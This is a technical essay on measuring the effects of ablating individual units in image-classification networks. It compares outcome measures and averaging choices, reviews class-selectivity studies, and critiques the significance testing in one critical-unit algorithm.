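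One remedy is to measure the margin, the difference between two logits. The exact formula still applies in fc2, where the ATE on the margin between 7 and 9 is −(w_7j − w_9j)·ā_j. However, a margin compares 7 with only one other class. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), compare it with all nine, because they equal the logit for 7 minus the logarithm of the sum of e^z over the other classes. Like the margin, they are unaffected by a common shift in the logits, but they are not a weighted sum of activations, so their ATEs in fc2 do not have a fixed total.

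### Logits or probabilities

In an earlier paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas argue for abandoning logits altogether, on the grounds that the probabilities are the intended output and the logits only an intermediate step. Training a network to produce particular logits would require target values for them, and standard training has none. Even the loss function that programmers call "cross-entropy with logits" applies softmax internally before comparing the result with a target.

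Methods that score parts of the input offer a partial test of whether to use probabilities or logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods in the Grad-CAM family tended to do better on probabilities, whereas methods that add up gradients along a path of inputs did better on logits. It also notes that current methods often don't make clear which of the two they use. These results don't carry over directly to removing a unit, but they give no reason to expect either choice to be right everywhere.

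The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities after removing the unit are from the intact network's, and is zero when they are identical.

| Neuron removed | Logit A | Margin A − B | Probability of A | Loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | −1 | −1 | −22.0 points | +0.386 | 0.204 |
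| h3 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +13.6 points | −0.250 | 0.052 |

All the outcomes except the logit correctly show no effect for h1. The probabilities respond so clearly to h2 and h3 because they lie between 38% and 82% on these images. A well-trained digit classifier is usually far more certain, which makes the probability a poor measure of a unit's effect.

### How certainty hides an effect

If removing a unit lowers the logit for the correct class by 2 and leaves the other logits unchanged, a probability of 50% falls to 12%, one of 99% falls to 93%, and one of 99.99% falls only to 99.93%. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of the language model Llama-2, calculates that going from 99% to 99.9999% requires increasing the logit by 9.22. This large increase raises the probability by less than one percentage point and its logarithm by only 0.01, so the loss barely changes either.

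This especially distorts averages. Suppose the network gives 99 out of 100 sevens a probability of 99.99% and the other a probability of 50%. If removing the unit lowers the logit by 2 on every image, the ATE on the logit is −2. The ATE on the probability is −0.44 percentage points, and the one uncertain image accounts for 86% of it. An engineer may want this second average, since only the uncertain image's label is at risk, but it mostly describes the unit's effect on that image rather than on sevens in general.

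Harmful units are even harder to find this way. On an image with a probability of 99.9%, removing a harmful unit can't raise the probability by more than 0.1 percentage points, whatever happens to the logit. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a similar limit in GPT-2 small. They swapped a name in a sentence, then restored the original activations of one component at a time and measured how far the right answer recovered. Earlier work had identified two components that push against the right answer. Both showed up in the logit difference between the two names and in the KL divergence, but only one showed up in the probability. This is probably because the right answer already had a low probability in the altered sentence, so a harmful component could lower it only slightly. They recommend the logit difference, partly because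 it can detect such components.

Accuracy is coarser than any of these. On 100 images it moves in steps of one percentage point, and removing a unit can change it only if the predicted class of some image changes. LeNet classifies more than 99% of test digits correctly, so for many of its 226 units the change in accuracy could well be zero. Accuracy is the right outcome for someone who wants to delete units without causing errors, but it can't rank units whose removal leaves it unchanged.

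### Removing filters and watching the probability

Studies of convolutional networks often use the probability anyway. Debbi (2021), in *Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced CexCNN, which rates a filter by how the decision would change without it. The method weights filters by responsibility and blame, two measures from a theory of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, and uses the result to locate the decisive regions of an image and to prune the network. Responsibility depends on how many causes must change together before the outcome does. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023) object in *SUNY* that responsibility counts causes but leaves out the size of the change. They instead use the relative drop in probability, (p − p′)/p, where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the removal. Dividing by p makes little difference when p is close to 1, so near-certain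 images remain a problem.

*CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) scores every filter in the last convolutional layer by the plain difference p − p′, so a positive score in this paper marks a helpful filter. Debbi uses the scores to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered very slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. The main test used 6,000 photographs and VGG16, a close relative of VGG19. When the attacker used the basic iterative method, which changes the image in many small steps, every filter scored zero or nearly zero, and the detector caught all of these images from that sign alone. Debbi concludes that they contain no causal features, meaning that no filter supports the wrong answer.

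Saturation would produce the same zeros. An attack that keeps altering a photograph to favour a wrong class can raise that class's probability so high that removing any one filter leaves it at practically 100%. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 17. If removing a filter lowers the log-odds from 30 to 25, the filter's score is zero because both probabilities round to 1.

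Several of Debbi's results fit this explanation. A related iterative attack left many filters with normal scores, but doubling the permitted alteration reduced nearly all scores to zero. A one-step attack, whose untargeted form left the network with notably low probabilities, distorted the scores but did not reduce them to zero. The basic iterative method changed the answer on at most about 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, compared with more than 90% of the large photographs. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the number of filters with a score of zero.

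However, the network's most confident clean photograph of each class still had filters with positive scores, so for this explanation to hold, the attack would have to make the network more certain than any natural image does. CausAdv does not test this explanation. Recomputing the scores on the log-odds would show whether it is right, because filters that support the wrong answer would then show an effect even at a probability of nearly 100%. The detector can be useful either way, since extreme certainty may itself be a sign of tampering.

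### Divergences and the missing sign

The KL divergence compares all ten probabilities, so it also registers changes among the wrong classes. But it can't be negative, and in the table it is positive both for h2, whose removal ruins the classifier, and for h3, whose removal repairs it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) draws the same contrast with the logit difference, which can rise or fall. The divergence therefore can't separate critical units from harmful ones without a second, signed measure.

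The divergence also shrinks as the network becomes more certain. According to a bound in *Learning to Infer* (2026), if no logit changes by more than c, the divergence is at most e^(2c) times one minus the intact network's highest probability. With c = 2 and a highest probability of 99.99%, the divergence can't exceed 0.0055, about a fortieth of the value for h2.

Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024), in *Neural Networks Decoded*, tried to combine a divergence with a sign. Their method, TRACER, replaces parts of the input image with a baseline value and records the response of each group of layers. It applies softmax to the group's outputs before and after the replacement, computes the KL divergence between the results, multiplies it by a term Δ for the change in those outputs, and averages over inputs. They call the divergence signed and describe Δ as the sign of the change, but the printed formula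 uses the absolute value of Δ, which removes the sign.

Applying softmax to a hidden layer also makes the result depend on the arbitrary scale of each unit. Suppose that a layer has two ReLU neurons, both with activation 1, and that blanking part of the image reduces the first to 0. Softmax turns the activations (1, 1) into 50% and 50%, and (0, 1) into 27% and 73%, which gives a divergence of 0.11. If the first neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights are divided by 10, the network computes the same outputs, but the layer now goes from (10, 1) to (0, 1) and the divergence is 6.0. The ATE of removing the neuron would be the same in both versions. The problem doesn't arise at the output layer, where the network itself applies softmax.

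Diallo and colleagues used TRACER to find redundant layers in an 11.7-million-parameter version of AlexNet that classifies MNIST digits, and then trained smaller networks on the same digits. The smallest had 0.06 million parameters and an accuracy of 99.48%, compared with 99.64% for the full-sized version. The result is weak evidence for the effect measure, because TRACER groups layers by the similarity of their activations and not by the divergence. It is also unsurprising, since LeNet exceeds 99% on MNIST with nearly the same number of parameters.

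## Averaging over one class or over all inputs

An ATE describes a unit on a particular set of images, and another set can give the same unit a different value or even the opposite sign. Consider an fc2 neuron whose activation averages 9 on sevens and 1 on every other digit. Its weight to the logit for 7 is 0.2, and its weight to each of the other nine logits is −0.2. Let the outcome be the logit of each image's correct class. By the formula for the last hidden layer, removing the neuron changes this logit by −0.2 × 9 = −1.8 on the average seven and by 0.2 × 1 = +0.2 on the average image of any other digit. If each digit makes up a tenth of the images, the ATE over all of them is

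0.1 × (−1.8) + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0

A neuron that never responds to anything has the same ATE.

The effects cancel because the outcome is a different logit for different images. Removing this neuron can never raise the logit for 7, and the ATE on that logit over all digits is −0.36. In earlier layers, effects can cancel even on a single logit.

The overall figure also depends on how common each class is. If one image in five were a seven, the neuron's ATE on the correct logit would be −0.2, and it would count as helpful. If one in twenty were a seven, the ATE would be +0.1, and the same neuron would look harmful.

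### Reporting the spread

Reporting the standard deviation next to the mean reveals the cancellation. If the effect is −1.8 on every seven and +0.2 on every other image, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.6, whereas both are 0 for the neuron that never responds. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of images, doesn't serve this purpose because it measures how precisely the mean is known. Over 10,000 images it would be only 0.006.

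Averaging absolute values also prevents cancellation. *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations* ranks units in a late layer of VGG-16 by the mean absolute change in the correct class's probability when a unit's outgoing weights are set to zero. On the logits of the example, the equivalent figure is 0.36. But a unit that lowers the correct logit by 0.36 on every image gets the same score as one that raises it by 0.36, so the measure can't separate harmful units from critical ones. The study also used only 20 photographs, all correctly classified and each from a different ImageNet class, so 980 of the 1,000 classes were not represented.

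An average over a single class also needs a measure of spread. Suppose that a fifth of all sevens have a bar through the stem, and that removing a unit lowers the logit by 9 for each of these and doesn't change it for the other sevens. The mean effect on sevens is again −1.8, but the standard deviation is 3.6. A histogram of the effects is more informative than either number here, because it shows two separate groups of sevens.

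### Which images to include

| Images in the average | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | How would removing the unit change the scores on this mix of inputs? | Effects on different classes can cancel |
| One class | How much does the unit contribute to the score when the image is a 7? | Leaves out the unit's effect on other digits |
| Correctly classified images | Which units support the correct decisions? | The intact network's decisions determine the sample |
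| Errors | Which units contribute to the mistakes? | There may be very few images |

An engineer who wants to delete units from a working product needs the average over all inputs, with the classes in the proportions expected in use. The average over sevens is more useful for explaining how a network recognises a 7. The LeNet heatmaps of Ahmad and colleagues show single-class averages for the digits 3, 7 and 8.

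Selecting images by whether the network classified them correctly can distort an ATE, because the unit being studied helps determine which images are selected. In the earlier example with four images of class A, removing h2 lowers logit A by 2 on the two images that the network classifies correctly. It has no effect on the other two, which the network misclassifies because h2 outputs zero on them. The ATE is therefore −2 on the correct images, 0 on the errors and −1 on all four. The −2 is accurate for the correct images but is twice the unit's average effect on class A.

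If the outcome is accuracy, selecting images by whether the network classifies them correctly determines the sign of any effect, because removing a unit can't raise accuracy on images that are already right or lower it on images that are already wrong. In the same example, removing h3 corrects both errors, but a study limited to correctly classified images would show no change. Misclassified images should therefore have a separate average, although LeNet makes fewer than 100 errors on the 10,000 test digits, or under ten per digit class on average.

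### Single units in a small digit network

Meyes, Lu and colleagues measured both kinds of average on MNIST in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019). Their fully connected network had two hidden layers, with 20 and 10 units, and classified 94.6% of the test digits correctly. They removed the first-layer units one at a time and recorded the change in accuracy, overall and for each digit.

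| Unit removed | Overall accuracy (points) | Main changes by digit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 lose more than 80 points each; 6 and 8 lose about 30 |
| 3 | −25.4 | 5 gains 5.7 points |
| 20 | −14.6 | Some of the 1s, 6s and 9s are lost |
| 19 | −11.6 | The loss falls almost entirely on 1 |
| 6 | −1.4 | Little change |

Removing unit 19 lowers overall accuracy about a quarter as much as removing unit 12. But only about 11% of the test digits are 1s, so removing a unit that mattered only for 1s could not lower overall accuracy by much more than 11 points, even if it made every 1 unrecognisable. Effects can also have opposite signs for different digits, as when removing unit 3 improved accuracy on digit 5. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training leads the network to misclassify a few images in order to get many more right.

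This limit on the drop in overall accuracy shrinks as the number of classes grows. With ten equally common classes, misclassifying every image of one class lowers overall accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and with 1,000 classes by at most 0.1.

### Selectivity and the overall loss

Morcos and colleagues first wanted to know why some networks generalise to new images and others don't. They trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and found that these networks lost accuracy sooner than normally trained ones as units were removed. Among 200 networks with the same architecture, all trained on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the five that generalised best also withstood removals better than the five that generalised worst. Networks that generalise well thus seemed to depend less on individual units. Morcos and colleagues then asked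 whether the units that respond mainly to one class, which researchers often single out for study, matter most.

They measured class selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. For a channel, they first averaged the activation over all positions in the map. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. For the fc2 neuron at the start of this section, it is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. The index is low for a unit that carries a little information about every class, so they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's activation carries about the class. The results were similar.

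They set each unit to zero and recorded the change in test loss over all classes. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and this change was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective channels again mattered no more than others.

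Morcos and colleagues concluded that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance, that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that explaining a network through such units may be misleading. They left open whether the same holds for units selective for a feature, such as an edge or texture, rather than a class.

The formula for fc2 makes a weak relationship less surprising, because the ATE depends on a unit's outgoing weights and the selectivity index doesn't include them. If the example neuron's weight to the logit for 7 were 0.01 instead of 0.2, its selectivity would still be 0.8, but its ATE on sevens would shrink from −1.8 to −0.09. A neuron with an activation of 9 on every digit has a selectivity of 0, but with a weight of 0.2 its ATE on sevens is also −1.8.

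With mean ablation over all digits, the ATE on sevens would be −1.44 for the selective neuron and 0 for the unselective one. Morcos and colleagues set activations to zero instead, so the constant part of an unselective unit's signal counted towards its importance.

### Damage to particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) accepted that removing a single unit barely affects overall accuracy, but disputed that overall accuracy is the right measure of a unit's importance. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scenes, and then removed units from each trained network. They calculated the loss of accuracy for each class separately and used the largest loss as a second measure of importance.

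One channel in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, while no single removal in the three plotted layers lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

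These figures are compatible because the 365 classes are equally common, so losing 50 points on waterfalls lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. The bed channel's overall loss of 0.2 points is about 73 points when summed across the classes, and 38 of those come from youth hostels and bedrooms. Averaging over all classes mostly dilutes the losses. Gains offset little of them, since Zhou and colleagues found only slight improvements in a few other classes.

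The largest of 365 losses is a biased measure, however. Removing any unit pushes some borderline images into the wrong class, and even if this happened at random, some class would have a larger loss than the others. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared removing single channels with removing random directions, which are random mixtures of all the channels in a layer. To remove a direction, they rotated the layer's activations, set one coordinate to zero and rotated them back. Removing a single channel generally caused a larger maximum loss, so chance alone doesn't explain the class-specific damage.

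They also removed several channels one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced a given class's accuracy. Removing five channels lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random channels made almost no difference. *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, a 2026 study of a general-purpose audio model, describes a similar contrast. Silencing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz impaired musical genre classification, while silencing random neurons had no effect. Both results concern groups of units, so they don't establish how much any one unit matters.

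### What remains in dispute

Morcos and colleagues averaged over all classes, while Zhou and colleagues looked for the worst-affected class. Their results agree on overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing the more selective channels in AlexNet did less overall damage. They differ on how well selectivity predicts damage to a particular class, and on whether selective units are worth studying.

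Zhou and colleagues call the correlation between selectivity and the largest class loss particularly strong. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, call it relatively weak and put it at about −0.22, where the minus sign means that more selective units tend to cause larger losses. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Barrett and colleagues report that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, but many were unimportant.

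A harder test is to predict which class a unit's removal will damage most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the channels of three AlexNets and tested it on two others that had started from different random weights. Given a channel's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, the classifier named the right class 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for uniform guessing. Selectivity therefore helps predict how a unit affects particular classes, but the classifier was still wrong for most channels.

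The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights did better in one respect, because it correlated with both the overall damage and the largest class loss. Large individual weights aren't necessarily the important ones, though. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) zeroed individual weights in networks trained on two sets of photographs. At most about 25% of the largest tenth of the weights were also in the tenth whose removal changed accuracy most, compared with about 10% expected by chance. They treat each weight as a "neuron", so the result complements the experiments on whole units rather than replicating them.

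### Layers pooled and layers apart

Some of the apparent conflict comes from mixing layers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, 50 for each training method. They ranked the units by mutual information with the class and removed them one after another. When they ranked both layers together, removing the least informative units first did more damage than removing units at random, as if informative units were harmful. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the least informative units first generally did less damage than random removal, and removing the most informative first did more.

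Amjad and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Each first-layer unit carries little information about the class, but the second layer depends on these units. Second-layer units carry more information, but many are redundant, so removing them has little effect. Ranking units from both layers together therefore puts most of the indispensable ones at the bottom.

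This explanation doesn't cover all the findings of Morcos and colleagues. They also calculated correlations layer by layer and still found a negative one in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation. Amjad and colleagues, who didn't test convolutional networks, found the relationship much less clear in networks trained with batch normalisation.

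Layer position also mattered in a later study. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed channels from ten copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. Removing the most class-selective channels first did less damage than removing channels in random order in the early and middle layers. It did more damage in the last layers, as one would expect so close to the class scores.

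### Did the network need to learn selective units?

Ablation measures what happens when a trained network loses a unit that was present throughout training. It can't show whether the network could have learned to do equally well with less selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

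Training reduces the loss, so a positive α encourages selectivity and a negative α discourages it. They averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers. They left out the output layer because it has to be class-selective.

In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Reducing selectivity further, to 0.12, brought accuracy back to about its original level. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about two points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value of α tested. At α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy was only about 25%.

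The penalty could have moved selectivity from individual units into combinations of them. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combination of activations with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The penalty therefore reduced selectivity in most of the network instead of only moving it, but information about the class remained concentrated near the output.

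These experiments show that a network can reach high overall accuracy with much less selective units, but not that the selective units in an ordinarily trained network have no effect. A neuron can have an ATE of −1.8 on sevens even if a differently trained network would recognise sevens without any neuron like it. The accuracies are also averages over all classes, so they can hide losses in individual classes, as the overall figures for removing single units did.

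Ranadive and colleagues also found that it matters when in training a network has selective neurons. In ResNet-50, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last ones. The network learned significantly less well if they strongly penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start, but its final accuracy was close to normal if the penalty began after the first epoch or later. When they applied the penalty only during the first few epochs, the network took more than 20 further epochs to recover.

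They conclude that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are largely left over from the beginning of training. They tentatively suggest that the network is nearly linear at first, so later layers can pass on crude class signals from earlier ones. Consistent with this, the activations of early and late layers were much more similar during the first few epochs than afterwards. It is still unknown how these early signals help the network learn, and encouraging even more selectivity at that stage didn't improve the result.

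## Effects in earlier layers and the selection of critical units

A unit below fc2 can change the logits only through other units. The signal of a conv1 channel, for example, passes through three more hidden layers before the output. At each step it mixes with the signals of other units, and part of it may raise a logit while another part lowers it. Researchers can remove the unit and measure the net effect, or cut some of its connections and measure only the effect that passes through them. Ahmad and colleagues use the second method in every layer below fc2 and use the results to decide which units a class depends on.

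### Total, direct and indirect effects

A drug may lower blood pressure directly and also indirectly, by causing weight loss. One can in principle measure the direct effect by giving the drug while holding weight constant. The indirect effect is harder to define because holding other variables constant never blocks the direct route, as Judea Pearl explained in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001). The solution is to withhold the drug and set the patient's weight to what it would have been with the drug.

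Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, write out these effects for a network's inputs. Let x be the treatment value of a variable X, x* its baseline value, and Z the variables through which X can act on the output Y. Z_x stands for the values that Z takes when X = x. Then

total effect = E[Y | do(X = x)] − E[Y | do(X = x*)]

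direct effect = E[Y | do(X = x, Z = Z_x*)] − E[Y | do(X = x*, Z = Z_x*)]

indirect effect = E[Y | do(X = x*, Z = Z_x)] − E[Y | do(X = x*, Z = Z_x*)]

In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a network predicts income from education, job and social status. Status influences education in the real world, but an ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so status cannot affect the prediction indirectly through education. Reddy and colleagues add such connections.

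The definitions also apply to hidden units. X is then the unit's activation, x is zero, x* is the activation in the intact network, and Z consists of the units in the next layer. Since no connection in LeNet skips a layer, an fc1 neuron's direct effect on a logit is zero and its whole ATE is indirect. In a ResNet, skip connections carry signals past some layers, so both effects can be nonzero.

Pearl also extended the idea to effects through any chosen set of paths. The path-selected effect is one of these, because only the chosen units in the next layer lose the signal. For example, suppose a unit u has activation 1 and feeds two units, p = u and q = u, and the output is 2 + 2p − 3q. The intact output is 1.

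| Effect of removing u | What changes | New output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | u is 0 for both p and q | 2 | +1 |
| Direct | u is 0, but p and q stay at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Indirect | u stays at 1, but p and q are 0 | 2 | +1 |
| Path-selected, through p | Only p loses the signal | −1 | −2 |
| Path-selected, through q | Only q loses the signal | 4 | +3 |

The last two effects add up to the total. According to *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012), the total effect equals the effect along a chosen set of paths plus the effect along all other paths, if one measures the second effect with the first change already in place. This condition makes no difference in the example because the output is a plain weighted sum.

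The order of the cuts does matter if the output is ReLU(p + q − 1). As in the earlier example of two units removed together, the separate effects are −1 and −1, but the total is only −1. Cutting the connection to p first has an effect of −1, and then cutting the one to q adds 0, which gives the correct total. The opposite order attributes the whole effect to q. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) sets out both orders for direct and indirect effects. Reddy and colleagues describe the total as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but they measure both from the baseline, so this doesn't generally hold in a nonlinear network.

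### From the logit down to conv1

The algorithm of Ahmad and colleagues takes a trained network, a class and a set of images of that class. They use validation images and assume that the network's outputs on them agree with the labels. If this means that they leave out misclassified images, the effects apply only to the network's correct decisions. The steps for the digit 3 in LeNet are as follows.

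1. Run the intact network on every image and record the logit for 3.
2. For each of the 84 fc2 neurons, set its weight to the logit for 3 to zero, run the images again and subtract the intact logits.
3. Test each neuron's effect at the 5% level. A neuron with a significantly negative effect is critical, and one with a significantly positive effect is harmful. The rest are neither.
4. Go down to fc1. For each of its 120 neurons, set all the weights to critical fc2 neurons to zero at once, leave its other weights alone, and test the change in the logit for 3.
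5. Do the same in conv2, cutting only the connections to critical fc1 neurons, and then in conv1, cutting only those to critical conv2 channels.

The method outputs a list of critical units with their connections and a second list of units, which the 2023 preprint describes as irrelevant and the 2024 version describes as harmful. The published graph for digit 3 has 13 critical fc2 neurons, so each intervention on an fc1 neuron cuts 13 of that neuron's 84 outgoing connections.

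The selection restricts only the first step of each route. When a conv2 channel loses its connections to the critical fc1 neurons, those neurons' outputs change, and this affects all 84 fc2 neurons, including the harmful ones. The measured effect therefore includes routes that pass through non-critical units.

Ahmad and colleagues justify the selection by arguing that manipulating every possible connection in a large network would take too much computation. This is true if one tests each connection separately, since the 10,080 connections between fc1 and fc2 would require about a million runs for 100 images. But cutting all of a neuron's connections at once takes one run per image, the same as cutting a selection of them, so the selection saves no time compared with measuring total effects. Its advantage is that it produces a graph in which each critical unit connects to critical units in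 the layer above.

Ahmad and colleagues timed the algorithm on 100 images of one class.

| Network | Images | Time for one class |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 23 s |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 27 s |
| ConvNeXt (tiny version) | ImageNet | 19 min 3 s |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 32 min 13 s |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 34 min 37 s |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 44 min 6 s |
| ResNet50V2 | ImageNet | 2 h 54 min 1 s |

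At these speeds, all ten MNIST digits take less than four minutes, while the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 121 days for ResNet50V2 on the same computer. The times for ConvNeXt, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2 already exclude the 10% of weights in each layer whose norms were closest to the mean, which Ahmad and colleagues skipped because such weights are probably similar. But weights with similar norms can have very different effects, and rescaling a ReLU unit changes the norm of its outgoing weights without changing its ATE.

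### A critical unit that lowers the score

In the example with u, p and q, removing p lowers the output by 2 and removing q raises it by 3, so p is critical and q is harmful. The algorithm then cuts only the connection from u to p, finds an effect of −2 and marks u as critical. But removing u altogether raises the output by 1, which would make u harmful, and someone who wants to delete u needs this total effect. Both figures are correct, because u activates both p, which supports the class, and q, which counts against it more strongly.

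The algorithm can also miss a unit that the class depends on. Suppose a unit v has activation 1, q = ReLU(2 − v), and the output is 5 − 3q. Removing v raises q from 1 to 2 and lowers the output from 2 to −1, so the total effect is −3. But removing q would raise the output, so q is harmful and the algorithm never cuts the connection from v to q. If v has no other connections, its path-selected effect is zero. The method leaves out whatever a unit contributes by suppressing harmful units.

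To find out how often the two effects disagree in LeNet, one could measure the total effects of the 142 units in the layers below fc2. On 100 images, this would take 14,200 additional runs, or about 15 seconds at the published speed.

### Three ways to read the significance test

Ahmad and colleagues write their criterion for a causal unit as

P{TE = 0} < α

with α = 0.05. Read literally, this means that there is less than a 5% probability that the intervention has no effect. A p-value is something else, namely the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. The difference can be large. Suppose that 100 of the 120 fc1 neurons have an average effect of zero and that the test detects the other 20. It will also mark about 5 of the 100 as significant, so a fifth of the significant neurons will have no average effect, even though each has a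 p-value below 0.05.

The 2023 preprint specifies a z-test, on the grounds that the null distribution is roughly normal in large samples, and the 2024 version specifies a two-sided t-test. The difference hardly matters with 100 images, since the thresholds are 1.96 and 1.98. The quantities being compared matter more, and the descriptions allow at least three readings of what they are.

In an invented example, removing an fc2 neuron changes the logit by −0.5 on average over 100 images, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The logits have a standard deviation of 2 across images, with or without the neuron. The ATEs of all the neurons in the layer average −0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

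| Comparison | Calculation | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's effects on the 100 images with zero | −0.5 / (0.2/√100) | −25 |
| The logits without the neuron with the intact logits, as two separate samples | −0.5 / √(2²/100 + 2²/100) | −1.8 |
| The neuron's ATE with those of the whole layer | (−0.5 + 0.12) / 0.4 | −0.95 |

The neuron is critical only under the first reading. That reading follows most naturally from the definition of the treatment effect as a difference on the same inputs, and it compares the two runs of each image. The second reading ignores this pairing, so the variation between images hides the effect.

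The supplement partly supports both alternatives. It refers to the difference between the outcome distributions under the two treatments, but it also says the test takes into account the mean and variance "over all possible changes in one subgraph", which suggests a comparison with other interventions in the same layer. However, a simple comparison of ATEs would rarely produce 13 critical neurons. If the 84 ATEs followed a normal distribution, only about two would lie more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean.

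Under the first reading, the test in fc2 takes no account of the size of the effect. By the formula for the last hidden layer, the effect on each image is −w·a, where w is the neuron's weight to the logit and a is its activation. The mean effect is −w·ā and the standard deviation is |w|·s, where s is the standard deviation of the activation. Dividing one by the other cancels the size of the weight:

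t = −sign(w) · √n · ā / s

A neuron with a weight of 0.001 therefore gets the same t as one with a weight of 1 and the same activations. A neuron can also pass if it is rarely active. If it has the same positive activation on 4 of the 100 threes and outputs zero on the other 96, t is 2.03 in magnitude, which is just enough for the neuron to count as critical with any positive weight.

### Significance grows with the number of images

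In the earlier layers, positive and negative effects can offset each other, but in a trained network they almost never cancel exactly. Nearly every active unit thus has some average effect, and whether a test detects it depends on the number of images. Suppose that removing a unit raises the logit by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then

t = 0.01 / (0.1/√n) = 0.1·√n

With 100 images, t is 1, and the unit is neither critical nor harmful. The effect becomes significant at about 385 images. With 6,000 images, roughly the number of training images per digit in MNIST, t is about 7.7 and the p-value is tiny. The algorithm then classifies the unit as harmful, although neither the network nor the effect has changed.

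A confidence interval avoids this confusion. With 6,000 images, the 95% interval for the effect runs from 0.0075 to 0.0125. It excludes zero, but the effect is only about a thousandth of a logit of 10. One could choose a minimum effect in advance, such as 1% of the mean logit, and call a unit critical or harmful only if the whole interval lies beyond it.

Testing many units at once can produce false positives however large the sample is. If none of the 84 fc2 neurons had any average effect, 84 tests at the 5% level would produce about 4 false positives, and tests of all 226 hidden units would produce about 11. Correlation between the units' effects doesn't change these expected numbers. Under the first reading, however, fc2 neurons can't produce false positives, because a neuron there has an average effect of zero only if its weight is zero or it never responds to the class, and then its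 measured effect is zero on every image. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 84 tests on 100 images, it raises the required t from 2.0 to about 3.5.

Ahmad and colleagues say their test controls the rate of false positives, but they describe no correction for the number of units. Mistakes also carry over from one layer to the next. If the algorithm wrongly marks one fc2 neuron as critical, it cuts an extra connection in each of the 120 interventions on fc1, which can change which fc1 neurons it selects.

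### Weakening the signal a thousand times

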